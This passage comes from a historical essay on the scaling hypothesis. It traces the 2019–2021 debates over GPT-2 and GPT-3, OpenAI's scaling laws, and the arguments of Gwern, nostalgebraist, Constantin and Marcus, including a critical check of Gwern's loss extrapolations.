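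This is the closest thing to the strong scaling hypothesis in the rationalist writing of early 2019. But it relies heavily on the comparison with the brain, and two systems can both predict while working differently. Alexander himself said it would be an exaggeration to claim that prediction is all the brain does. He cited LAMBADA as the most direct evidence that GPT-2 takes a whole passage into account, but the model's most common mistake on that test was predicting a word that could not end the sentence, as the missing word had to. He also did not estimate how much bigger a model would have to be.

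In *GPT-2* (2019), a blogger summarised his posts that March and took the thesis to be that all intelligence is predictive modelling, so that general AI is in some sense a linear extrapolation from GPT-2. The blogger disagreed, and expected engineers to develop a differently wired network for each kind of task, as evolution had done with the regions of the brain. This view is close to what Gwern later called the weak scaling hypothesis.

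Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who also wrote for this audience, was alarmed by the same samples for a different reason. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) reported that they all looked normal when she skimmed them, but she noticed errors when she concentrated. In the samples, a scientist names the unicorns after their distinctive horn, and in the next sentence they have four. The morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Surgeons reconstruct John F. Kennedy's brain from a sample taken near his upper chest. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

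Constantin concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test, but only against people who weren't paying close attention. She borrowed Robin Hanson's word "babbling" for talk that follows from which words usually go together, with no deeper structure. Hanson thought most student essays and many public lectures were babble. Constantin suspected that machine learning could now do the effortless part of human thought, but generally not deliberate reasoning.

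The two agreed on GPT-2's mistakes but disagreed about their cause. If Alexander was right, contradictions like the four-horned unicorn should become rarer as models grow. If effortful reasoning is a separate faculty, larger models should write smoother prose but keep contradicting themselves. Nobody could settle this in 2019 with one family of models, and even the largest still made such mistakes constantly.

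### Nostalgebraist and Gary Marcus on language

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, whose essays also appeared on LessWrong, approached GPT-2 through an old dispute in psychology. At the end of 2019 he argued against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of deep learning, using Marcus's own earlier work.

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus had argued that the mind uses rules with variables. English speakers, for example, can add "-ed" to any verb, even one they have just made up, such as "out-Gorbacheved." Marcus pointed out that a neural network can implement a rule without its designer intending it, so a network that learned the past tense would not show, as many psychologists assumed, that people need no such rules. Of the 21 past-tense networks he reviewed, the ones that worked best came closest to having rules. He wrote that the useful question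 was which design features a successful network needs.

By 2019 Marcus was arguing that deep learning has only a mass of correlations and no direct means of handling compositionality, the way the meaning of a sentence comes from the meanings of its parts. Nostalgebraist replied that GPT-2 plainly writes grammatical English, with long clauses nested correctly and irregular verbs in the right form, which no program could do in 2001. By the reasoning of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, a network that succeeds at this must contain some of the structure he was looking for, and psychologists ought to be studying it.

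One reader objected that grammar was the easy part. When asked about a dog's legs, GPT-2 had written that a dog has as many as a man but fewer than a gorilla. Nostalgebraist accepted that a model trained only on words does not connect them to things. But he thought this was trivially true of language models, and that Marcus was wrong to extend it to deep learning in general. His answer seems fair on syntax, but it does little to support the larger claim that a text predictor comes to understand the world.

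Nostalgebraist was enthusiastic about GPT-2, but he insisted that its success came from the Transformer, which he called a real advance in how networks represent language, and not from training an undifferentiated network on more data. His enthusiasm was therefore not an argument for scaling, either. Another reader disagreed and gave an 80% chance that older designs would catch up within three years, given better training techniques, but Transformers were still the standard three years later.

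Marcus returned to the subject in January 2020. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, contrasted two old views of the mind. Nativists, including Marcus, hold that people are born with some mental machinery, such as a universal grammar or a basic grasp of physical objects. Empiricists hold that learning and experience are nearly enough on their own. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a very well-funded test of empiricism and concluded that, because so much data and computing had produced so little understanding, it was time to invest in other approaches.

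### How common the scaling view was on LessWrong

There is no poll of what LessWrong users thought about scaling in 2019, but few expressed this view in the discussions of GPT-2. One short post, *Implications of GPT-2*, came about as close to it as any. Its author would not have been surprised if a later version could write one side of a Turing-test conversation, and suggested that people could then use it to imitate an organisation of AI safety researchers and have them solve the safety problem. A reply doubted that GPT-2 was a step towards passing any strong version of the test.

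Other users were less enthusiastic. One compared GPT-2 to a giant compressed lookup table, and another saw no evidence that it had more potential to generalise than competing lines of research, such as automatic searches for better architectures. A commenter on Constantin's blog guessed that general AI might be 75 years away if scaling up statistical methods was enough, but he thought it probably wasn't, in which case general AI would take longer. A later commenter on nostalgebraist's essay saw steeply diminishing returns in the first models with more than 10 billion parameters. Many people found GPT-2 interesting, but few argued that it mainly needed to be larger.

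Gwern spent much of that year experimenting with the model. He retrained it on poetry, and Alexander published some of the poems. When Alexander asked whether GPT-2 could learn chess from written lists of moves, Gwern passed the idea to his collaborator Shawn Presser, who had a version running within about a week. It played weakly, but it had learned to play from the lists alone.

### OpenAI's scaling laws

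In the same week of January 2020 as Marcus's essay, OpenAI released measurements that supported the opposite view. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the work with Sam McCandlish, and Amodei guided it. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many Transformers on an extended WebText of 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. The team also varied the depth and width of the networks, how much earlier text the model could see, and how many tokens it processed between updates.

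The shape of the network hardly mattered. A very wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model shaped like GPT-2. The type of architecture did make a difference, because the older LSTM design matched the Transformer on the first words of a passage but did worse on later ones.

Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two were not holding the model back:

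| Limiting quantity | Loss in nats per token | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training data, D, in tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

The large constants in the formulas depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The main result is the exponents, which are small. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. But the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, a far wider range than Hestness and colleagues could show for language in 2017. The evidence for the data law covers only a little over two orders of magnitude.

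To compare training runs, the team used the rule of six operations per parameter per token, which comes from a simple count. When a Transformer processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4 more. As a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

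The rule leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers. It also leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is minor unless the passage is very long relative to the size of the network. In the standard setup, a model trained for 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens. For the largest model, the rule gives 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion, or 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is about 14 petaflop/s-days.

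A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a big model briefly or a small one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues worked out which combination gives the lowest loss, and found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. Their formulas give the following for a tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Best model size | Training tokens | Loss | Perplexity |
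|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 nats | 14.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 2.37 nats | 10.7 |
| Change | × 5.4 | × 1.9 | 11% lower | 25% lower |

So ten times the compute takes the model from a choice among about 14 tokens to one among about 11. (Compute here means the least that could reach the given loss, with very small batches of text at each step. A run at a practical batch size needs about twice as much, which is why the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives 1.8 for the top row.)

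Researchers normally trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. The formulas implied that they should stop much sooner, at about 10% above the loss the model would eventually reach, and use the compute saved to train a larger model. Compared with training to within 2% of the eventual loss, this approach reached the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large and 65% less compute. The size did not have to be exact, since a model 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute. The team wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that the formulas gave far too little weight to data, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examined the discrepancy.

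For the scaling hypothesis, this was strong evidence that loss falls predictably with scale, but much weaker evidence about general ability. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in step with loss on WebText, so the models were not just learning patterns specific to pages popular on Reddit. But Kaplan and colleagues did not test what the models could do, and they said the link between loss and performance on useful tasks still needed investigation. They thought a smooth curve might hide sudden changes in ability, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. They also had no theory of why the scaling laws held, and warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws.

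The team thanked Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher working on forecasts of AI progress, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts. Some of LessWrong's circle therefore knew about these results early and may have influenced how the team presented them. The measurements were OpenAI's own and came four months before Gwern's essay.

The laws could not hold for ever, and the team calculated where they would fail. A model 5.4 times larger needs about 3.5 times the data to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text. The recipe for allocating compute gives it only 1.9 times. This shortfall grows with compute until the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and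 a loss of 1.7 nats, though the team thought each figure except the loss could be out by a factor of ten. They suggested that a model at that point might have learned everything reliable that can be learned from text. They described the point as many orders of magnitude away, but it was a factor of about 700 from their own largest run, and within months OpenAI had covered most of that distance with GPT-3.

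## GPT-3 and Gwern's essay, May 2020

OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), at the end of May 2020. It described a Transformer with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The largest earlier dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. The team kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged. They simplified how some layers compare tokens, which saves computing, and let the model take in 2,048 tokens at a time. GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in its size and training data, so it tested the scaling hypothesis more cleanly than a model with a new design would have.

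### How OpenAI trained GPT-3

To measure the effect of size, OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens each. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, the closest in size to GPT-2, took 27.5 petaflop/s-days of compute to train. GPT-3 took 3,640, or 132 times as much.

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The raw download was 45 terabytes, and much of it was poor, so the team trained a small program to tell ordinary Common Crawl pages from better collections, such as the WebText pages behind GPT-2, and used its scores to choose which pages to keep. They also removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. Then they added books, Wikipedia and a larger WebText, and sampled more often from the sources they trusted most. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but covered less than half of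 the filtered Common Crawl. People who describe GPT-3 as GPT-2 made bigger tend to forget that OpenAI also put a good deal of work into the quality of the data.

The paper's list of contributions is also evidence of who wanted such a model. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and used their scaling laws to guide the model's size and the amount of data. Sutskever is listed as an early advocate of scaling such models, and Amodei designed and led the research. The team again thanked Christiano, this time for early discussions of language model scaling.

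### Few-shot learning

Few-shot learning means doing a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. For example, a user can type several English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, and GPT-3 continues the pattern by translating it. The model's parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples after that prompt. The researchers usually gave it 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the prompt, and compared its scores with those it got from one example or none.

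| Test | Task | No examples | Few examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | Detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Winogrande | Who or what a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exams | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
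| DROP | Reading that involves counting and sums | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

The earlier systems in the last column had extra training for the task, except on LAMBADA. GPT-3 beat the record on two of these tests and was far behind on the reading exams. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, it scored 71.8. BERT-Large, a much smaller model from 2018, scored 69.0 after training on the tasks, and the record was 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

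The gap between scores with and without examples often widened as the models grew, which suggests that larger models make better use of examples. LAMBADA illustrates this. GPT-2 had needed a filter there to rule out words that could not end the sentence. With GPT-3, the team rewrote each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put several solved exercises first. This format cut accuracy by almost 20 points for the smallest model but raised it by 10 for the largest, which could work out from the examples what kind of answer the exercise required.

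Arithmetic improved most abruptly. When given examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and harder problems less than 10% of the time.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it met in training, and they thought the answer varied by task. It must have learned to translate during training. In another test, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so it probably learned to solve them from the examples in the prompt.

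OpenAI had tried to remove the test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. The team rescored the model on only the questions that did not overlap with its training text. Most scores hardly changed, and the team marked or left out the doubtful results.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, was also more cautious about the future than its results might suggest. Other researchers had recently cited small gains on the LAMBADA benchmark to argue that increasing hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. The paper replied that this path still looked promising, but also warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". It reasoned that training gives every token equal weight regardless of importance, and that a model trained only on text has no experience of the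 physical world. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. The paper suggested learning goals from people, using reinforcement learning and adding images. Amodei, Sutskever and Kaplan all co-wrote the paper, which stops well short of the strong scaling hypothesis.

### How Gwern came to write the essay

Gwern had expected less of GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he recalls guessing that OpenAI's next model would have about 100 billion parameters. He had also thought, based on Turing-NLG and other large models, that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that it might be hard to justify going further. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, he called GPT-3 "the crucial test", because a model so much larger than GPT-2 should have been unimpressive if scaling didn't work. He saw a chart of few-shot learning in the paper's first pages and decided that Moravec,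 Kurzweil and Legg had been right. Then he saw people on Twitter saying that GPT-3 showed how badly scaling worked, since it didn't even set records, and he was angry enough to write a reply.

The test was reasonable but loose. He had not written down beforehand what would count as impressive, so his critics on Twitter could find the same scores disappointing.

Gwern first published the essay in his newsletter, *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), and later moved it to its own page. One passage describes an OpenAI music model as "just weeks" old. OpenAI released that model on 30 April 2020, so he probably wrote the passage in May or June.

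Gwern starts from the claim that prediction error keeps falling as networks grow. He then argues that the last small reductions in error require reasoning, and that a large enough network can't achieve them by memorising, so it has to learn general rules. If all this is right, scale is enough to produce general ability.

GPT-3 was good evidence for the starting point. It extended OpenAI's measurements of the scaling law to about 100 times more compute, and the loss stayed close to the predicted line. Gwern wrote, apparently in those first weeks, that "the scaling curves still are not bending!" Brown and colleagues thought there was perhaps a slight bend.

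### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Gwern supports the next step by describing what a language model learns as its loss falls. He gives the loss per character instead of per token, and says in a footnote that the numbers are only illustrative. They come from his experience training small networks that predict one character at a time.

| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
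|---|---|
| Nothing, so every byte is equally likely | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Spelling, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Some word order and grammar | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| (A human reader) | about 0.7 |

The early gains are large and easy. The model learns letter frequencies almost at once, because every character provides evidence about them. Words take longer, because any particular word may not appear in a dozen samples. The model then learns associations between words. If "Jefferson" has just appeared, "Washington" may be close, so the model assigns some probability to a "W", and once the "W" appears, it can predict the rest with near certainty. At this stage, its output is spelled correctly but makes no sense.

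To improve further, the model has to use the order of the words. In "Jefferson was President after", the word "after" helps predict who is named next, once the model has seen many such sentences. Simpler programs that count short sequences of words do worse here because they can't reliably close a bracket or quotation mark that opened long before. Next, the model learns to use pronouns correctly, which lowers its error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Later improvements are even smaller. Gwern estimates that a mistake like calling a character in a story alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the error.

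This leaves a gap of more than 0.4 bits between a good model and a human reader. Gwern thinks the gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong, including physical common sense, logic, the direction of an argument and the motives of a dozen people scheming at a dinner. Learning any one of these improves the model's predictions very slightly on a few texts, and a model that had closed the gap would have learned them all.

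To argue that such small numbers matter, he compares them with human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and people do such things thousands of times. They differ in rare choices, so good judgement barely affects an average over everything a person does, even though one bad decision out of millions can put someone in prison.

This explains persuasively why a tiny reduction in loss can matter, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's reply that a model could achieve one by memorising more instead of reasoning. Gwern partly avoids this problem by asking how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts as well as a person "for every string". But that is a much stronger condition than an average of 0.7 bits, because a model could reach the human average while still predicting worse than people on exactly the sentences that require thought.

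### From memorised answers to general rules

Gwern needs a reason to think that a network will not just store more and more text. He pictures a large network as containing a huge number of small ones, each a possible way of predicting the data. Some memorise, some rely on superficial cues and some follow a general rule. Memorisation and superficial cues are easiest to learn, so they dominate early in training, which he sums up as "neural nets are lazy".

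Gwern's main example is addition. He thinks a network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general method of adding would take up. With little data, storing them is the better solution. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and a table of them all would be enormous, so after enough examples the simplest way to predict the answers is to add. The passage now cites a 2021 paper, so he revised it at least once after 2020.

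He explains few-shot learning in the same way. A large body of text contains many small, slightly different tasks, and learning each separately is inefficient. Training therefore favours a general method of working out the task from the context. He guesses that GPT-2 was too small or trained too briefly to learn this method, and that GPT-3 learned it.

Gwern also gives examples from outside language. In the video game CoinRun, programs that practised on a few hundred levels learned those levels and got worse at others, but after thousands of levels they began to manage new ones. OpenAI trained the controller of a robot hand in millions of varied simulations, and it learned to test its surroundings and adjust to them while in use. Researchers did not design either ability into the networks. These cases support Gwern's view that varied data matters as much as size. But he selected successful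 cases, and he says that researchers still heavily debate why large networks generalise.

GPT-3's arithmetic is more direct evidence that it was not simply repeating memorized answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. The model also made mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, that someone reciting from a table would not make.

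On OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 was somewhere between having memorized sums and having learned the rule for addition. If it had known the rule and made independent slips at a constant rate per digit, its 80% accuracy on three-digit additions would imply about 70% on five-digit ones. Its actual five-digit accuracy was only about 10%. Gwern attributes much of the shortfall to tokens, which break long numbers into irregular pieces, and reports that writing the numbers with commas markedly improves five-digit addition. Tokens may well account for a good part of the shortfall.

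### The doubts Gwern raised himself

Gwern writes that the case for pretraining had "never struck me as convincing", even though he couldn't fault its logic. It felt to him like a magic trick, in which someone combines a little information theory with a human benchmark and produces intelligence. Several known methods would solve any problem in theory. One is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, which would need an impossibly large computer. He thought predicting text might be another method that works only in theory.

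Gwern could think of several ways for it to fail in practice. Reasoning might leave such a faint trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The models might be too small by an absurd factor, such as 100 orders of magnitude. Abstract thought might require a different architecture, so that existing ones would stop improving while still performing poorly, however large they became. Or a model might use all its capacity on facts and style.

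He then dismisses the list with "But apparently, it would've worked fine." He means that the method only needed more compute and data, but no one would risk that much on it until a few believers at OpenAI got a few million dollars' worth of computing.

GPT-3 answered one of these doubts by showing that useful general abilities can appear before prediction is nearly perfect. It was plainly worse than people at many things, but it could already pick up new tasks. The results could not show whether developers would later run out of training text or whether Transformers' performance would level off at some larger size, and OpenAI's paper left both possibilities open.

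Gwern also went beyond the evidence when he said that recurrent networks, the older design for text, would probably have worked too, and that the Transformer's main advantage was efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, did worse than Transformers on the later words of a passage, which is a serious weakness for a model that has to learn from examples earlier in its prompt.

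### The loss calculation

To estimate how far scaling might go, Gwern took a formula that OpenAI had fitted to its models, where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

It gives these results:

| Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3,640 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 100 times | 364,000 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times | 3.64 million | 1.24 | 3.5 |
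| 2.2 million times | 8 billion | 0.86 | 2.4 |

The losses appear to be in nats per token, since Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law uses nats and gives a similar value, 1.76, for GPT-3's compute. The 1.73 comes from the fitted line, and GPT-3's measured loss may be slightly higher if the curve does bend.

Gwern's comparison with GPT-2 mixed bits and nats. In consistent units, the loss fell by about a quarter, not by half. Even the corrected comparison is rough, because GPT-2's figure is for WebText and GPT-3's is for its own mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Using OpenAI's formula to predict both losses avoids this problem. The predicted loss falls from 2.19 at 27.5 petaflop/s-days, the compute of the model closest to GPT-2's size, to 1.73 at GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a drop of about a fifth.

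The correction helps his argument. He asked what another cut of about 30% would bring, if halving the loss had brought so much. But if all the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came with a cut of only a fifth to a quarter, the next thousandfold increase in compute would be a bigger step, because it cuts the loss by 28%.

Gwern's estimate of the compute needed to reach human level is much weaker, and he introduces it with "If we irresponsibly extrapolate". He had no human score on GPT-3's test text, so he compared GPT-3 with people using other tests. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without examples and 1.9 with them. OpenAI had put people at 1 to 2, but he could not find the source of that figure. On another test, GPT-2 had scored 43, and one rough estimate for people was 12. From these figures he guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a human. He therefore halved GPT-3's score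 of 1.73 to get 0.86 for humans, and calculated from the formula that reaching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

However, Gwern's evidence is in perplexities, and the formula gives losses. If people have half of GPT-3's perplexity instead of half its loss, their loss is 1.04 nats and the answer drops to about 40,000 times. A bigger problem is that his account of what models learn gives people a loss of 0.7 bits per character, and GPT-3 was already below that. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word, or roughly four characters, so 1.73 nats per token is only about 0.6 bits per character. The texts differ, and estimates of human prediction vary widely, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3 predicted text better than people do. But GPT-3 was clearly less capable than a person, so either 0.7 is the wrong figure or a model can match people's average loss and still lack much of their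 ability.

The extrapolation also assumes that the formula continues to hold, but Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down not far beyond GPT-3's scale. With enough compute, the formula predicts a loss of almost zero, which is impossible for text that isn't completely predictable.

Gwern gave two dates for human-level prediction but treated neither as a firm forecast. If the largest training runs kept doubling in compute every 3.4 months, they would reach the 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute needed in about six years, which he gave as 2027. He thought this result was a good reason to expect the doubling to stop. His second date, 2038, was when a run of that size would cost $1 billion, if the cost started at about $10 trillion in 2020 and halved every 16 months.

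He took the 16-month figure from work by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI, and described it as covering improvements in both hardware and methods. But according to the summary that Gwern linked in his newsletter, it measures algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods had reduced the compute needed for a fixed standard of image recognition since 2012. It doesn't include cheaper chips, so by his own reasoning the date should have been earlier than 2038.

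### His diagnosis of the laboratories

Gwern thought that the other laboratories had the machines to scale up but didn't believe in scaling. He saw a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware for much stronger AI already existed but nobody had used it to build one. He estimated that GPT-3's computing cost about $5 million. Models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little for a large company or a government and almost nothing compared with the cost of a particle accelerator. Training also creates a second overhang, because the machines that trained a model can then run thousands of copies of it.

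The main passage on the laboratories seems to date from about the end of August 2020, because it refers to "a quarter year" since GPT-3. In it Gwern describes OpenAI as a start-up that believes it knows an important secret, that the scaling hypothesis is true. In his account, large, simple models would produce impressive results, which would attract money to pay for larger models. He thinks this is why OpenAI, originally a charity that lived on donations, set up a company that could take investment. He also thinks OpenAI would have had no regrets if scaling had failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's methods.

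DeepMind had the opposite incentives. It had Google's funding, a large staff and years of private code. Gwern thought DeepMind believed that AGI would require many separate algorithms. If so, a rival would have to reproduce all of this, and DeepMind had no need to hurry. He expected it never to "bet the company" on one project. He considered Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, too practical, and supposed that it had built GShard, a very large translation model, mainly because Google Translate might use it. He dismissed Facebook's laboratory and Tesla as uninterested. Chinese companies were harder for him to judge, but he suspected that easy money for surveillance and online shopping was drawing them away from general AI.

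Gwern based all this on published papers, interviews and Twitter, as an outsider, and the record of published models only partly supports it. After GPT-2, Nvidia trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion, all before GPT-3 came out. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as continuing this trend. Other companies were therefore making their models larger, but in smaller steps. Google's and Microsoft's models were each less than twice the size of the one before, whereas GPT-3 was about ten times the size of Microsoft's. Gwern knew about these models, and thought their makers were content to stay small. A laboratory might also have been training something larger in secret, and three months was too short a time to tell. Gwern recognised this possibility when he asked whether DeepMind or Google Brain had an equivalent of GPT-4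 under way.

Gwern's emphasis on belief also came partly from Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, whom he quotes above this part of the essay. Sutskever had explained his field's slow start by saying that, besides data and compute, the missing piece was "conviction" that the two would work together.

### The forecast about an arms race

Gwern expected larger models, and thought the next step should be 100 to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. He guessed from the graphs that a model with 10 trillion parameters would master many of the existing tests, including Winogrande, on which GPT-3 scored 78% and people scored 94%. But he doubted that many organisations would join in. In the essay's abstract, which he wrote after OpenAI gave some outsiders access to GPT-3 that summer, he says it is "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", let alone start an arms race.

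Gwern's prediction that competitors wouldn't quickly follow OpenAI is in some tension with the rest of his essay. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because scientists work quite differently on a problem they know has an answer. By that reasoning, the release of GPT-3 had revealed OpenAI's secret, and competitors with more money and more chips should have followed quickly. Gwern thought they wouldn't because he believed researchers had invested too much in other approaches to admit they were wrong, and would sooner dismiss GPT-3 on Twitter than ask for tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

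Gwern is harshest about experts' forecasts. In the abstract, he writes that AI researchers have no coherent account of how progress happens, and that they would make the same public statements about risk whether or not the scaling hypothesis were true. In a footnote dated December 2020, he complains that almost none of them would say which abilities a model with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would have. The challenge was fair, but he didn't answer it himself, apart from his guess about test scores. He names Moravec, Sutskever, Legg, Amodei and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as people who had seen what was coming. But he picked them in hindsight, and doesn't count people whose equally confident predictions were wrong.

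Gwern said he would change his mind if organisations other than a few large laboratories and EleutherAI, a new volunteer group, started to train very large models. On 26 October 2020 he noted that no new dense model had passed even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters.

Researchers' opinions may have been changing faster than the models. That same month, OpenAI and Stanford University held a workshop on GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and that several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. The participants were not a random sample of the field, but they did not show the scorn that Gwern's essay attributes to experts. An editorial note from October 2025 now answers "Roughly, yes" to the essay's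 question of whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race.

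## The dispute on LessWrong after GPT-3, 2020 to 2021

GPT-3 divided LessWrong within days. Scott Alexander described the split in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (10 June 2020). He broadly trusted both Gwern and nostalgebraist on AI, but they disagreed "pretty strongly" about what GPT-3 meant, and Alexander said he didn't know enough to settle it. Both expected bigger models to predict text better, but they disagreed about how much smarter this was making the models.

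In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern describes the title of nostalgebraist's post, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", as the consensus of the time. That may have been true among AI researchers, but not on LessWrong. The most popular comment under the post disagreed with it, and so many users voted the post down that one user objected to the downvotes, saying the post was civil and well reasoned.

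### "GPT-3: a disappointing paper"

Nostalgebraist (2020) was more disappointed in OpenAI's paper than in GPT-3 itself. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what a much bigger Transformer could do, which people didn't yet know. In his view, everybody knew this by 2020, and GPT-3 only showed it again with bigger numbers.

He also thought OpenAI had not shown that GPT-3 learned much from the examples in its prompt. On the SuperGLUE tests, one example in the prompt raised its score, but further examples added little. For arithmetic, OpenAI put 50 solved problems in the prompt. If GPT-3 had already learned to add from its training text, a few examples would be enough to show it the task, and he asked what it could still learn from the fiftieth. Alternatively, GPT-3 might have worked out the rules from the examples, as it might for any formal system. That would be general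 reasoning, which he doubted a language model had. He later suggested testing which explanation was right with "fake arithmetics", in which the plus and minus signs have unusual meanings.

He thought OpenAI had neglected one of its most interesting results. The researchers told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and the model used the word correctly in a sentence. Linguists give children similar tests, and earlier language models had trouble with them. OpenAI reported success with all six words it tried but didn't investigate further.

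The most popular reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI. He said that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that the same architecture would become more capable with scale, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. Another commenter was now 90% confident that language models would keep scaling, up from 60%, and put the chance of some sort of transformative AI within five years at 30%, up from 20%. Gwern compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the proverbial hostile referee.

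The longest argument was with a user called dxu, over how to read the graphs in the paper's appendix. Nostalgebraist saw many tests on which few-shot scores had almost stopped rising by 175 billion parameters, still well below the scores of models with task-specific training. Dxu pointed to other tests, such as yes-or-no questions and unscrambling words, on which scores rose little among smaller models and then jumped, so a flat curve might just mean that the model was not yet big enough. Nostalgebraist rechecked the graphs and decided that most of these jumps were noise. Each graph had only eight models, too few for either of them to prove their interpretation.

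One of the flat curves turned out to be misleading. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A commenter reported that a user named Matt Brockman had since closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt, with no extra training. This weakened nostalgebraist's case that scores had levelled off, but it supported his complaint that OpenAI's few-shot scores were a poor measure of the model's ability.

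In a later review of his post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it but withdrew his remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting Transformer paper one could imagine in 2020. He admitted that he had assumed nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work, and that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 had "blindsided" him. In his experience, a few days preparing training data for a task tended to give better results than few-shot prompts. But a company that sells one model for thousands of tasks cares less about being the best at each, and it has a commercial reason to train a bigger model.

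### Attempts to extrapolate

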